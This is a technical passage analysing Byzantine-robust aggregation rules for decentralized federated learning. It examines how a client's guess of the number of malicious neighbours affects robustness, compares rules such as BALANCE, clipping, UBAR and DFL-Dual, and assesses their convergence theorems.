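They measure a rule by a coefficient κ. Take any n vectors x₁ to xₙ, and let S be any n − f of them, with mean x̄_S. The rule A is (f, κ)-robust if it always satisfies

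$$\|A(x_1,\dots,x_n)-\bar{x}_S\|^2 \le \kappa\cdot\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\|x_i-\bar{x}_S\|^2$$

The left side is the squared distance between the rule's output and the mean of the inputs in S. The right side is κ times the variance of those inputs. The inequality must hold for every S because the server cannot identify the benign inputs. With κ = 0.33, for instance, the output is at most 0.58 standard deviations from the benign mean.

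When the guess g is lower than the true number f, some rules, including the trimmed mean, have no finite κ. Suppose seven benign inputs are all 0, three malicious inputs are all M, and the rule drops two values at each end. One of the six remaining values is M, so the output is M/6. The benign inputs have no spread, so the permitted error is zero for any κ, but the attacker can make M arbitrarily large. Chen and colleagues also construct a training problem in which this mistake makes the model's loss grow without limit. They prove only that such rules exist, not that every rule fails this way. The coordinate-wise median doesn't use a guess, so it avoids this problem.

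**A guess that is too high.** When g is at least f, a rule that withstands g malicious inputs also withstands f, but its coefficient cannot be smaller than

$$\frac{g}{n-f-g}$$

With ten inputs, this gives the following lower limits on κ:

| Malicious inputs f | g = 0 | g = 1 | g = 2 | g = 3 | g = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| 1 | Too low | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
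| 2 | Too low | Too low | 0.33 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| 3 | Too low | Too low | Too low | 0.75 | 1.33 |
| 4 | Too low | Too low | Too low | Too low | 2.00 |

With two malicious inputs, guessing four instead of two triples the limit from 0.33 to 1.0. With none, the same guess still gives 0.67.

The formula comes from a case in which the same inputs fit two different sets of malicious inputs, so a rule with a high guess has to ignore an honest minority in case it is malicious. Six inputs are 0 and four are 1. A rule that has to withstand four malicious inputs must output exactly 0, because the four ones might all be malicious, and the benign inputs would then be six zeros with no spread. If instead only two inputs are malicious and both are zeros, the benign inputs are four zeros and four ones, with a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25. The output of 0 then has a squared error of 0.25, so κ is at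 least 1.0.

The figures in the table are lower limits, and actual rules may do much worse. Chen and colleagues prove that replacing each input with the average of the n − g inputs nearest to it, and then applying Krum, comes within a factor of 84 of the lower limit. That factor is far too loose for predicting the error in a real system, so the formula is mainly useful for comparing guesses.

Their experiment shows the same pattern. Sixteen clients trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten classes, through a server that used the trimmed mean. Either zero or four clients sent random noise. The table gives the percentage of test images the model classified correctly.

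| Guess | No attackers, very different data | No attackers, similar data | Four attackers, very different data | Four attackers, similar data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.6 | 80.2 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 51.9 | 78.3 | 11.5 | 25.7 |
| 4 | 48.5 | 77.9 | 54.6 | 75.8 |
| 7 | 43.4 | 77.9 | 43.7 | 74.0 |

Guessing three attackers when there were four lowered accuracy by about 50 percentage points on similar data and left it close to chance on very different data. Guessing seven lowered it by about 2 points on similar data and 11 on very different data. The theory also predicts that high guesses do more harm when data differ, because the lower limit on the training error is g/(n − f − g) times G², where G² measures how much the benign clients' gradients differ. Random noise is a weak attack, however, so the results in the two bottom rows may be better than they would be against an attacker who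 keeps its models close to the benign ones.

Guessing too low can ruin the model, while guessing too high only lowers its accuracy, so a client that knows nothing might always choose the highest guess the theory allows, which is four out of ten. The trimmed mean then drops four values at each end and averages the middle two, which gives the median. A client can use the median without choosing a number because the most pessimistic guess is already built in, but it loses accuracy as a result. This fits Fang and colleagues' attack-free test with three digits per client, where the median did poorly and averaging, which amounts to a guess of zero, did far better.

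### What carries over from a server to a neighbourhood

The results about κ cover a single use of an aggregation rule on n vectors, whether a server or a client applies it. A DFL client can therefore use the table above with n as its number of neighbours and f as the number of malicious ones. If the client includes its own model as an input, n rises from 10 to 11, and the limit at f = g = 2 falls from 0.33 to 0.29. If the client instead mixes in its own model after aggregation, a self-weight of 0.5 halves the aggregate's error, but this doesn't make up for a guess that is too low.

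The results about training don't carry over to DFL. Chen and colleagues' server sends every client the same model at the start of each round, so benign models differ only because the clients trained on different data. DFL clients start each round from different models, which adds to the variance on the right side of the inequality. An attacker can increase it further by pushing different benign clients in different directions. The error is also measured from the mean of a client's benign neighbours, and the mean of ten neighbours with unusual data may be far from the mean of the whole network.

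A server also has only one f, whereas each of the 16 benign clients in the default network has its own. If they all guess two, about five of them guess too low on average. Those five clients may then send badly wrong models to their neighbours. A client with only two malicious neighbours could therefore receive four or five bad models, and its guess would fail to protect it even though it was correct.

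A server that samples some of its clients in each round has part of this problem, because the number of malicious participants varies. An analysis of this case by Allouah and colleagues (2024), cited by Chen and colleagues, requires the assumed malicious share to be higher than the true share in the whole population. A DFL client needs a similar safety margin.

### When malicious neighbours may be the majority

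All of Chen and colleagues' results assume that fewer than half of the inputs are malicious. They cite an earlier proof that the problem is otherwise unsolvable.

Suppose six of a client's ten neighbours send the value 0 and four send 1. The right answer is 0 if the four are malicious and 1 if the six are. A rule that uses only the received values gives the same output in both cases, so it must be off by at least 0.5 in one of them. If the four sent 1,000 instead of 1, that error would be at least 500, even though the benign neighbours agree perfectly.

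Knowing the exact number of malicious neighbours wouldn't solve the problem. A client that knew six of its ten neighbours were malicious could look for a group of four that agree, but the attacker could make four of its clients agree on one value and the other two send something else. The client would then see two groups of four that look equally honest. Knowing the whole graph wouldn't help either, unlike in He and colleagues' example of two groups joined by a single edge.

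To break the tie, the client needs evidence that the attacker didn't supply, such as its own model, its own data or a neighbour it trusts for outside reasons. If its own model is at 0.1, the group at 0 looks more plausible. BALANCE and other rules use the client's own model as a reference in this way. This can mislead a client with unusual data, whose own model may lie closer to the malicious group.

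How often a client faces this situation depends heavily on how many neighbours it has. The chances below are for a very large network where malicious clients are placed at random and make up 20% of the total.

| Neighbours per client | 2 | 4 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least half are malicious | 36% | 18% | 3.3% | 0.3% |

Even a 3.3% chance per client affects many clients in a large network. With 10,000 clients, 2,000 of them malicious, and ten neighbours each, about 260 of the 8,000 benign clients would have at least five malicious neighbours. About 50 would have six or more. The median and Krum offer no guarantee for those clients, even though four fifths of the network is honest.

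In the default test this cannot happen, because four attackers cannot make up half of a client's ten neighbours. If the same 20 clients formed a ring, a benign client would have a 39% chance that at least one of its two neighbours is malicious. Dropouts and delayed messages can also create a malicious majority. If three of a client's six benign neighbours lose their connection, its four malicious neighbours still satisfy an F-local limit of four, but the malicious ratio rises from 0.40 to 0.57.

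### Whether clients can estimate the number during training

The aggregation rules need an upper limit on the number of malicious neighbours, but a client can infer only a lower limit from its neighbours' behaviour, even though it receives hundreds or thousands of models from each of them over a training run. A neighbour that sends absurd models is faulty or malicious, so two such neighbours show that the number is at least two. No observation can show that it is *at most* two, because a malicious neighbour can follow the protocol for as long as it likes.

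Chen and colleagues' proof contains an extreme version of this. To show that a high guess limits how well training can go, they have the malicious clients train and report exactly as benign ones do. The limit therefore applies even when the models contain no trace of an attack.

A client might estimate how many of its neighbours are malicious by counting how many send outlying models. For example, a client with ten neighbours, three of them malicious, might start with a guess of four. The malicious neighbours send honest models for the first 1,999 of the 2,000 rounds that Fang and colleagues use for MNIST, so the client sees no outliers and lowers its guess to one. In the last round, all three send a large value M. The trimmed mean drops one M and the lowest value. Two of the remaining eight values are M, which shifts the average by about M/4. With a self-weight of 0.5, the client's final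 model moves by about M/8, and no training follows to repair it.

An attacker can also push the estimate up. Suppose two benign neighbours are the only ones with pictures of the digit 7. The malicious neighbours send models close to those of the other benign neighbours, which makes the two look even more unusual. The client counts these two as attackers, raises its estimate and loses the information about the digit in their models. The damage is limited, unlike when the estimate is too low, but it falls on the clients whose data is most needed.

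More communication gives clients better evidence of misbehaviour but doesn't remove this limit. If clients signed their models, two benign neighbours could compare what a third client had sent them in the same round. Two different signed models would prove that the third client was malicious, since a benign client sends everyone the same model. Without signatures, a malicious client could falsely accuse a benign one. Even with signatures, an attacker can pass this check by sending everyone the same model. Clients could also ask their neighbours how many attackers they have found, but malicious neighbours can lie, and an honest answer describes a different neighbourhood.

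Because low guesses are much more dangerous than high ones, a careful client would use such evidence only to raise its guess, never to lower it. This makes estimation much less useful, because a client that starts low is exposed until it first notices an attack, and one that starts at four out of ten cannot raise its guess any further.

An upper limit on the number of malicious neighbours has to come from outside training. Twenty hospitals that audit one another's systems might reasonably assume that an attacker could take over at most two of them at once. Each hospital could then safely use a guess of two. The threat model has to list this limit as something benign clients know, and a fair test has to include a client with two malicious neighbours.

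## Choosing an aggregation rule that does not need the number

A client that has no outside limit on the number of malicious neighbours needs an aggregation rule that doesn't require one. The median qualifies, but it loses accuracy even when nobody attacks. Most other rules of this kind judge each neighbour separately by comparing its model with something the client already trusts, usually the client's own model. Somebody still has to decide how much the two may differ, and that decision can also be wrong. But it depends mainly on how much honest models differ, which an organiser can measure, whereas the attacker controls the number of malicious neighbours.

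### How BALANCE works

BALANCE is the rule that Fang and colleagues designed for this threat model. After local training in round t of T, client i accepts neighbour j's model if

$$\|w_i - w_j\| \le \gamma\, e^{-\kappa t/T}\, \|w_i\|$$

The left side is the Euclidean distance between the two models, and ‖w_i‖ is the length of the client's own. The setting γ fixes the limit at the start of training as a fraction of that length, and κ fixes how fast the limit shrinks. Fang and colleagues let it shrink because they expect benign models to move closer together as training converges. The client averages the models it accepts, a set written S_i, and mixes the average with its own model:

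$$w_i^{\text{new}} = \alpha\, w_i + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{1}{|S_i|}\sum_{j \in S_i} w_j$$

Suppose a model has only two parameters and the client's own model is (3, 4), which has length 5. With the default γ = 0.3 and κ = 1, the limit falls from 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 in the first round to about 0.55 in the last. The table assumes the client's own model stays the same.

| Received model | Distance | First round (limit 1.5) | Last round (limit 0.55) |
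|---|---|---|---|
| (3.5, 4.5) | 0.71 | Accept | Reject |
| (3, 5.4) | 1.40 | Accept | Reject |
| (6, 8) | 5.00 | Reject | Reject |

In the first round, the client averages (3.5, 4.5) and (3, 5.4), which gives (3.25, 4.95). With α = 0.5, its new model is about (3.13, 4.48). The client stops accepting (3, 5.4) about 7% of the way through training, and it stops accepting (3.5, 4.5) about 75% of the way through.

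The model (6, 8) points in the same direction as the client's own but is twice as long. A single distance limit restricts both length and direction. At γ = 0.3, an accepted model is between 0.7 and 1.3 times as long as the client's own and points at most 17.5 degrees away from it. By the last round, these limits have narrowed to between 0.89 and 1.11 times the length and about 6 degrees.

The limit also bounds how far malicious neighbours can move this client in any one round, however many there are. Every accepted model lies within the limit, so their average does too, and with a self-weight of 0.5 the client moves only half the distance to that average. Its neighbours can therefore move it by at most 0.75 in the first round and 0.28 in the last. Small movements in the same direction can still add up over 2,000 rounds, unless the client's own training undoes them.

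BALANCE is cheap. A client computes one distance per neighbour and sends no extra messages.

The best self-weight α depends on whether the filter works. When malicious clients sent Gaussian noise, Fang and colleagues measured an error of 0.05 for BALANCE with α = 0.1 and 0.10 with α = 0.9, so clients gained from giving their neighbours more weight. The trimmed mean showed the opposite pattern under an attack designed against it, with an error of 0.80 at α = 0.1 and 0.43 at α = 0.9. A client that doesn't know the attacker's strategy can't tell in advance which case it is in, which is a reason to keep α near the middle of its range.

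### When the limit is too loose or too tight

A larger γ loosens the limit. At γ = 1, a client in the first round accepts a model of all zeros, and at γ = 2 it accepts (−3, −4), the exact reverse of its own model. Fang and colleagues found that the error rises when γ is too large. They found that it also rises when κ is too large, because clients then reject honest neighbours. At κ = 5, the limit ends at 0.2% of the model's length.

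A tight limit first harms clients whose data differ. Their models may never get as close together as BALANCE requires, because each round of local training pulls every model back towards its owner's data. If the models of two honest hospitals settle at a distance of 0.15 times their length, then under the default settings the hospitals stop accepting each other's models about 69% of the way through training. The defaults were loose enough in one hard case, where every client had data for only three digits and nobody attacked. BALANCE's error there was 0.10, the same as for plain averaging.

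If a client accepts none of its neighbors' models, |S_i| is zero and the average is undefined. Fang and colleagues' pseudocode for BALANCE has no branch for this case, so implementers have to add one. The natural choice is for the client to keep its own model for that round, as if α were 1.

Code that treats an empty average as zero would be much worse. The client's model would shrink from (3, 4) to (1.5, 2), and its limit would fall from 1.5 to 0.75 as a result. Honest neighbours near (3, 4) would now be about 2.5 away, so the client would reject them as well. Unless local training restored the model quickly, the model would halve again in the next round.

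Keeping the client's own model is safe, but it can hide a failure. A client that rejects every neighbour's model in every round trains alone, and in the MNIST test its error is 0.29 instead of 0.10. An implementation should therefore record how many models each client accepts per round. A low count shows that the client is getting little from the network, though the cause may be either malicious neighbours or a limit that is too tight.

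The common initial model matters for the same reason. Two independent random vectors of equal length in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular, so the distance between them is about 1.4 times their length. Clients that started from such models would all reject one another at γ = 0.3. Fang and colleagues report that BALANCE remained robust when clients started from different models, so those models were probably much closer together than independent random ones.

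Acceptance also need not be mutual, because each client's limit depends on the length of its own model. A client with a model at (4.08, 5.44) has a model length of 6.8 and a first-round limit of 2.04. It accepts a neighbour's model at (3, 4), which is 1.8 away, but the neighbour's limit is 1.5, so the neighbour rejects the first client's model. Only the client with the longer model then learns from the other.

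### Shortening distant models instead of rejecting them

In self-centred clipping, or ClippedGossip, a client never rejects a model. He and colleagues define the update as

$$w_i^{\text{new}} = w_i + \sum_{j} W_{ij}\,\mathrm{Clip}(w_j - w_i,\ \tau_i), \qquad \mathrm{Clip}(z,\tau) = \min\!\left(1,\ \frac{\tau}{\|z\|}\right) z$$

W_ij is the fixed weight that client i gives to neighbour j, and τ_i is the clipping radius. If a neighbour's model is further than τ_i from the client's own, the client shortens the difference to length τ_i and keeps its direction.

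With the same three models as before and a radius of 1.5, the client uses (3.5, 4.5) and (3, 5.4) unchanged. The difference between (6, 8) and its own model is (3, 4), which it shortens to (0.9, 1.2), so it treats (6, 8) as (3.9, 5.2). If it gives itself and each neighbour a weight of 1/4, its new model is about (3.35, 4.78). Sending (6000, 8000) instead of (6, 8) would have exactly the same effect. With a radius of zero the client trains alone, and with an infinite radius it uses plain averaging.

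Fixed weights protect a client with unusual data better than rejection does. Suppose the client's model is at (3, 4), its nine honest neighbours' models are each 1.6 away, and its one malicious neighbour sends a model 1.4 away. Under BALANCE, the client rejects all nine honest models in the first round and accepts the malicious one, which then receives the neighbours' entire share of the weight and moves the client's model by 0.7. Under clipping with a radius of 1.5 and equal weights of 1/11, the malicious model moves the client's model by only 0.13, and the honest neighbours keep almost all their influence.

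The disadvantage is that clipping never excludes a neighbour's model entirely. If four of ten neighbours are malicious and push in the same direction, they can move the client by up to 4 × 1.5/11 = 0.55 in every round, even with extreme models that BALANCE would ignore.

In theory, clipping has only a modest advantage over rejection. *Byzantine-Robust Gossip* compares the two on the simpler problem of agreeing on an average. Honest nodes approach agreement at similar rates under both, but the guarantee for rejection covers only a quarter as much malicious influence. The comparison sets thresholds using the number of malicious neighbours and involves no local training, so it doesn't directly show how BALANCE compares with clipping.

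#### Data that only a few neighbours have

An experiment by He and colleagues shows that aggregation rules can lose information even when every client is honest. They joined two fully connected groups by a single edge and gave one group the digits 0 to 4 and the other the digits 5 to 9. When clients in the first group used any of the trimmed mean, UBAR or the geometric median (the point with the smallest total distance to all inputs), the group reached only about 50% accuracy because its clients discarded the one model from the other group. Clipping did as well as plain averaging.

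With a second edge between the groups, the other three rules all rose above 50% only when clients also used bucketing, which means averaging the received models in small random batches before applying the rule. BALANCE is newer than this experiment, but it could fail in the same way if the models at the two ends of the joining edge drift further apart than its limit. Each group would then lose the other's digits.

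#### Whether clients can compute the radius

The guarantee that He and colleagues prove for clipping relies on a particular radius:

$$\tau_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{\delta_i}\sum_{j\ \text{benign}} W_{ij}\,\mathbb{E}\,\|w_i - w_j\|^2}$$

Here δ_i is the total weight that client i gives to its malicious neighbours, and the sum covers only its benign ones. To compute this radius, the client would need to know how many of its neighbours are malicious, which ones are benign, and how far away the benign ones are on average. If it knew which neighbours were benign, it could ignore the others.

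The radius depends heavily on the number of malicious neighbours. Suppose a client has ten neighbours with equal weights, and every benign neighbour's model is at distance 1 from its own. The formula gives a radius of 3 if one neighbour is malicious and 1.22 if four are. If the client assumes one is malicious when four are, those four can move its model by up to 1.09 per round, compared with 0.45 under the correct radius.

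He and colleagues therefore suggest an adaptive radius, which a client derives from the distances to its closest neighbours. They report that this radius is slightly smaller than the theoretical one and that small changes to it hardly affect the results. But the adaptive method takes δ_max as an input, so the client still needs the missing number.

*Byzantine-Robust Gossip* proposes a simpler method, in which each client sets its radius to clip exactly twice as many models as it has malicious neighbours. With two malicious neighbours out of ten, it clips the four most distant models to the distance of the nearest of those four. The paper calls this method practical because clients don't need to know who is malicious, but they still need to know how many are. It suggests using the largest number the client wants to tolerate instead. The guarantee then holds up to that maximum, but a high maximum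 reduces performance when there is no attack. With ten neighbours and a maximum of four, the client clips eight models every round. With a maximum of six, the rule sets the radius to zero and the client stops learning from its neighbours.

Only a constant radius can be set without knowing the number of attackers, but an organiser still has to choose its value. Because the radius is an absolute distance, a value that suits a small model may be far too tight for a large one. BALANCE's limit scales with the norm of the model's parameter vector, so it transfers more easily between models of different sizes.

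Readers comparing published results for self-centred clipping should check which version each experiment used. The version that Fang and colleagues describe limits only a model's length, so a client at (3, 4) would use the reversed model (−3, −4) unchanged. The original rule, from He and colleagues, limits the received model's distance from the client's own, so the same client with a radius of 1.5 would treat the reversed model as (2.1, 2.8). Fang and colleagues measured an error of 0.91 for self-centred clipping on MNIST under three attacks. If they ran the version they describe, these results are weak evidence against the original rule.

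### Testing models on the client's own data

A client can also test each received model on its own data. In UBAR's second stage, the client draws a random batch of its training data and computes the loss of each model that passed the first stage. It keeps the models whose loss is no higher than its own model's. If its own loss is 0.50 and the remaining models score 0.42, 0.48, 0.55 and 2.30, it averages the models that scored 0.42 and 0.48. This stage needs neither a count of attackers nor a preset threshold, because the client compares each loss with its own.

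The client needs the malicious ratio only in the first stage, to decide how many of the nearest models to keep. The ten distances alone don't show where the benign models end and the malicious ones begin. Without the first stage, the client wouldn't need the ratio, but it would have to run all ten models on its data and rely on the loss comparison alone to stop every attack.

A test based on loss is poorly suited to detecting backdoors, because an effective backdoored model has a normal loss on clean data. The test is also easy to pass early in training. With ten classes, an untrained model has a loss of about 2.3, and so does a malicious model that gives every class the same probability.

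UBAR also has trouble when clients hold different data, since a model trained mostly on threes will do badly on a client whose images are mostly sevens. He and colleagues even write that UBAR works only for IID data. The results of Fang and colleagues fit this view. When each client had images of three digits and nobody attacked, UBAR's error was 0.42, compared with 0.10 for averaging. Either of UBAR's stages could be responsible, because both favour neighbours with similar data.

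If no model passes UBAR's test, the client uses the one with the lowest loss, according to He and colleagues. This avoids BALANCE's undefined average, but the client accepts a model that has just failed the test. If all the models left after the first stage are malicious, it accepts a malicious one.

Knowing the ratio doesn't make UBAR safe either. Fang and colleagues gave each client its true ratio, but UBAR's error still rose to 0.90 when 10% of clients were malicious and trained on features replaced with extreme random values.

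### Comparing directions and choosing between clusters

FLTrust, which rescales accepted models to the length of the client's own, needs neither a count nor a setting. A client accepts any model that points less than 90 degrees away from its own. For a client at (3, 4), the model (5, 0) is 53 degrees away, so the client accepts it at full length, although it lies 4.5 away and BALANCE would reject it. An attacker's model can therefore be far from the client's and still be accepted. On MNIST, FLTrust's error reached 0.88 under the attack designed against the trimmed mean. Fang and colleagues attribute such failures instead to clients with different data wrongly rejecting many honest neighbours, though both problems can occur together.

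Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-robust Decentralized Federated Learning via Dual-domain Clustering and Trust Bootstrapping*, designed a rule called DFL-Dual for clients most of whose neighbours are malicious. In each round, a benign client carries out six steps:

1. It measures the Euclidean distance between every pair of models, including its own.
2. It creates a small artificial dataset for each model. It picks labels at random and adjusts the inputs until training on them would change the model in roughly the way that its owner's training did. It then compares these datasets in pairs with the Wasserstein distance, a measure of how much one distribution would have to change to match another.
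3. It adds the two distances, with an adjustable weight on the Euclidean one, and caps the sum at a constant C₁.
4. For each client j, it splits the remaining clients into two clusters according to their distance from j. It picks the cluster with the higher trust score, which is the average cosine similarity between the cluster's models and its own. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors agree in direction and is 1 when they point the same way.
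5. It adds up the distances between j and the members of that cluster, divides the total by the corresponding total for itself, and caps the result at a constant C₂. This gives j's divergence rate.
6. It splits all the clients, including itself, into two clusters by divergence rate, picks the one with the higher trust score and aggregates that cluster's models.

A client does not need to know the number of malicious clients because it uses its own model to choose between two clusters. Without that reference, colluding clients could get their cluster chosen by sending similar models. When Sun and colleagues tested a variant that picked the more compact cluster instead, the success rate of one backdoor attack on MNIST rose from 0.5% to 95%.

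*Supplementary Material for CVPR'2024 Paper* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports an extreme test in which eight of ten clients were malicious. The two benign clients were neighbours, and all their other neighbours were malicious. When the malicious clients flipped the labels of their MNIST images, DFL-Dual reached 96% accuracy. A variant of Krum, in which each client knew the number of malicious neighbours and kept the models nearest to its own, reached less than 1%. This suggests that malicious models were closer to a benign client's own model than the other benign client's model was, in which case knowing the number did not help.

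The test doesn't show that DFL-Dual found the honest neighbour, because the results include no client that trained alone, and such a client might have done nearly as well. DFL-Dual can also leave a client training alone. A client's cosine similarity with itself is 1, the maximum, so if step 6 puts the client in a cluster of its own, it picks that cluster. Step 6 also always produces two clusters, so a client may discard honest neighbours when nobody is malicious. This did little harm in a test with ten benign clients, where DFL-Dual converged about as well as ordinary aggregation.

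The published formulas also appear to allow models of the wrong length, because cosine similarity ignores length. Suppose the client is at (3, 4), two honest neighbours send (3.5, 4.5) and (3, 5.4), and several malicious neighbours all send (30, 40). If the clustering separates the two groups, the malicious cluster has a trust score of exactly 1, while the honest cluster scores 0.997, even with the client's own model in it. The client therefore picks the malicious cluster and ends up with a model ten times too long. A limit on length would prevent this. The adaptive attack that Sun and colleagues tested doesn't cover this case, because its malicious clients tried to stay close to the average benign model.

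DFL-Dual is also harder to deploy than BALANCE. Step 2 uses the change that local training made to a neighbour's model, so the client needs to know the model that neighbour started the round with, which in DFL differs for every client. Sun and colleagues have clients send their number of training epochs and batch size along with their model, and a malicious client could misreport both. With ten neighbours, a client has to build 11 artificial datasets and compare 55 pairs in every round. The organiser also has to choose the weight in step 3, the caps C₁ and C₂, and a scaling factor for step 2 that magnifies the differences between clients in later rounds. Sun and colleagues give no values for these four settings in the paper or the supplement.

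### Checking a claim that a rule needs no count

The number of malicious neighbours can be built into a rule under another name, such as the fraction of models to keep, a percentile of the distances, the number of models to clip or the largest number to tolerate. A reader can check for this by listing every value the code needs before the first round and asking whether the right value would change if one more neighbour became malicious. UBAR's fraction and the theoretical clipping radius would both change. BALANCE's γ passes the check if the organiser chose it from the differences between honest models, but not if it came from tests against a particular number of attackers.

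Assumptions about the whole network need the same scrutiny. *FedSharp* (2026), for example, considers clients on a directed ring, where each client sends its model to the next S clients. It assumes that at most b nodes are Byzantine and that they are placed at random. The rule fits this threat model only if clients can run it without knowing b, so a designer should check whether b determines any of the rule's settings or appears only in the analysis. The random placement matters too, because an attacker who held S consecutive positions would supply every model that the next client receives.

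### Setting a limit without seeing an attack

An organiser can choose γ and κ by running a trial with trusted clients and recording the relative distance ‖w_i − w_j‖/‖w_i‖ for each pair of neighbours in every round. If nearly all these distances stay below 0.2 at the start, γ = 0.3 leaves some margin. The final limit is γe^(−κ). To keep the two hospitals from the earlier example connected at a relative distance of 0.15, κ can be at most ln(0.3/0.15), or about 0.69, so the default of 1 would separate them.

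The trial is only useful if its clients differ as much as the real ones. Splitting public data evenly among the trial's clients would make the limit too tight for hospitals with different patients. A wider limit accepts more unusual honest models, but it also lets attackers' models deviate by the same extra amount.

Clients might instead adjust the limit themselves, for instance by loosening it until they accept at least three neighbours. This avoids an empty set but again depends on the number of benign neighbours, because it is safe only if there are at least three. A client with two benign neighbours and eight malicious ones would keep loosening its limit until it accepted a malicious one. Keeping its own model for the round is safer, although the client learns less.

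BALANCE is a reasonable first choice for a closed group with a common initial model and a trustworthy organiser, provided the code explicitly handles the case where a client accepts none of its neighbours' models. Clipping with a constant radius is worth testing alongside it if some data can reach a client only through one or two neighbours.

| Rule | What replaces the number | Who sets it | Main way it fails | Where it fits |
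|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | A built-in worst-case guess | Nobody | Ignores honest minorities and gives way to a malicious majority | Similar data and many neighbours |
| BALANCE | A distance limit relative to the client's own model (γ and κ) | The organiser, from a trial with honest clients | The client accepts nobody, or gives one malicious neighbour all its neighbours' weight | A common initial model and moderately different data |
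| Clipping, constant radius | An absolute distance | The organiser, again for each type of model | Malicious neighbours always keep some influence | Groups with different data and few links between them |
| Clipping, theoretical radius | Nothing, since it requires the malicious weight and the identity of the benign neighbours | No client can | Clients can't compute it | Proofs only |
| Local clipping from *Byzantine-Robust Gossip* | The largest number of malicious neighbours to tolerate | The organiser or the client | The true number exceeds the maximum, or a high maximum costs accuracy | Networks with an outside limit on the number |
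| UBAR | A loss comparison, though the first stage still needs a fraction to keep | The client's data set the loss standard; the organiser or client sets the fraction | Rejects honest neighbours with different data | IID data and a cautious guess at the fraction |
| FLTrust | A fixed angle of 90 degrees | Nobody | Accepts models that point far away from the client's own | A baseline for comparison |
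| DFL-Dual | A choice between two clusters | The organiser, without published values to start from | Leaves the client alone, or picks malicious models of the wrong length | A likely malicious majority and small models, with an added length limit |

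## Checking what the convergence theorems promise

Fang and colleagues support BALANCE with two convergence theorems, which bound how far a benign client's model can end up from a good one under any attack. Such a guarantee would be useful here because tests can only cover attacks that someone has already thought of. Its value depends on how realistic the theorems' assumptions are and how tight the bound is.

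### The two theorems

Let F(w) be the average loss of a model w over all the clients' training data, and F* its lowest possible value. Both theorems assume the following:

- The loss is smooth: the gradients of F at any two models differ by at most L times the distance between the models.
- Each benign client's small-batch gradient is, on average, equal to the gradient of F, and its variance is at most σ². This amounts to assuming IID data.
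- Throughout training, every benign client's model has length at most ψ, and the gradient of F at that model has length at most ρ.
- The benign subgraph is connected.

Theorem 1 also assumes that F is strongly convex, which means that it is shaped like a bowl with a curvature of at least μ everywhere. This is true of simple linear regression but not of neural networks. If η is the learning rate, which sets the size of a training step, then after T rounds

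$$\mathbb{E}[F(w_i^T)-F^*]\le(1-\mu\eta)^T\,[F(w_i^0)-F^*]+\frac{2L\eta\sigma^2}{\mu}+\frac{2\gamma\rho\psi(1-\alpha)}{\mu\eta}$$

The first term comes from the starting error and shrinks every round. The middle term comes from the randomness of small batches. The last term is the harm that neighbours can do, and further training doesn't reduce it. The theorem requires η to be at most the smaller of 1/(4L) and 1/μ, and γ to be at most ρ/(Lψ(1 − α)).

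Theorem 2 drops strong convexity, so it can cover neural networks, and limits the squared length of the gradient instead:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbb{E}\|\nabla F(w_i^t)\|^2\le\frac{2[F(w_i^0)-F^*]}{\eta T}+4L\eta\sigma^2+\frac{4\gamma\rho\psi(1-\alpha)}{\eta}$$

A short gradient means that training has almost stopped making progress, which can also happen at a poor model.

Fang and colleagues emphasise that BALANCE converges as fast under attack as ordinary training does without an attack. This is true of the first term in each formula, which describes how quickly the error approaches its limit, but the last term can make that limit very large.

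### Why the number of malicious neighbours drops out

The proof follows a single client. In one round its model changes by

$$w_i^{t+1}-w_i^t=-\eta\, g(w_i^t)+(1-\alpha)\frac{1}{|S_i|}\sum_{j\in S_i}(w_j-w_i)$$

where g is the small-batch gradient, S_i is the set of neighbours whose models the client accepts, and the models in the sum are those after local training. The first part is ordinary training and the second is the pull of the neighbours. BALANCE's distance limit bounds this pull however many neighbours are malicious. Under the theorems' assumptions, it is at most (1 − α)γψ, or 0.15ψ with γ = 0.3 and α = 0.5.

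Because the loss is smooth, this limit on movement means that the neighbours can raise the expected loss by at most 2γρψ(1 − α) per round. Under strong convexity, training also multiplies the gap between F(w) and F* by 1 − μη each round. If training halved the gap every round and neighbours added 1, the gap would settle at no more than 2. In general, this upper bound is the added amount divided by μη, which gives the last term of Theorem 1.

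This argument does not involve the rest of the graph. Fang and colleagues call the connectivity assumption critical because it rules out a benign client with only malicious neighbours, but they never use it in their proofs of the two theorems, so the limit also holds for such a client.

However, the proof treats even honest neighbours only as a possible source of harm. The last term vanishes at α = 1, when a client ignores all its neighbours, so the guarantee is strongest there. The theorems therefore bound the harm from taking part but don't show any benefit.

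Collaboration clearly helps in the MNIST test, where clients that train alone do much worse. The theorems don't show this benefit, partly because they assume IID data, with which a client could approach F* on its own. About four fifths of an MNIST client's images show the same digit, so its average gradient is not the gradient of F. Neither theorem therefore applies to that test. Of the five datasets, only the synthetic one is IID.

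### How tight the limit is

The assumptions already limit the error before anybody applies BALANCE. Under strong convexity, F(w) − F* is at most the squared length of the gradient divided by 2μ. Since no benign client's gradient is longer than ρ, its error can never exceed ρ²/(2μ). The last term of Theorem 1 is smaller than this trivial limit only if

$$\gamma<\frac{\rho\,\eta}{4\psi(1-\alpha)}$$

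Comparing the last term of Theorem 2 with the trivial limit ρ² gives the same condition. With γ = 0.3 and α = 0.5, ρ/ψ has to exceed 0.6/η. For the learning rates that Fang and colleagues used, this works out as follows:

| Dataset | Learning rate η | ρ/ψ must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic regression data | 0.0006 | 1,000 |
| MNIST | 0.0003 | 2,000 |
| Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) | 0.006 | 100 |
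| Human Activity Recognition (smartphone sensor data) | 0.003 | 200 |
| CelebA (celebrity faces) | 0.00005 | 12,000 |

ηρ must exceed 0.6ψ, so a single training step must be able to move a model by more than 60% of the largest norm any benign model reaches. Training steps are normally far smaller than that.

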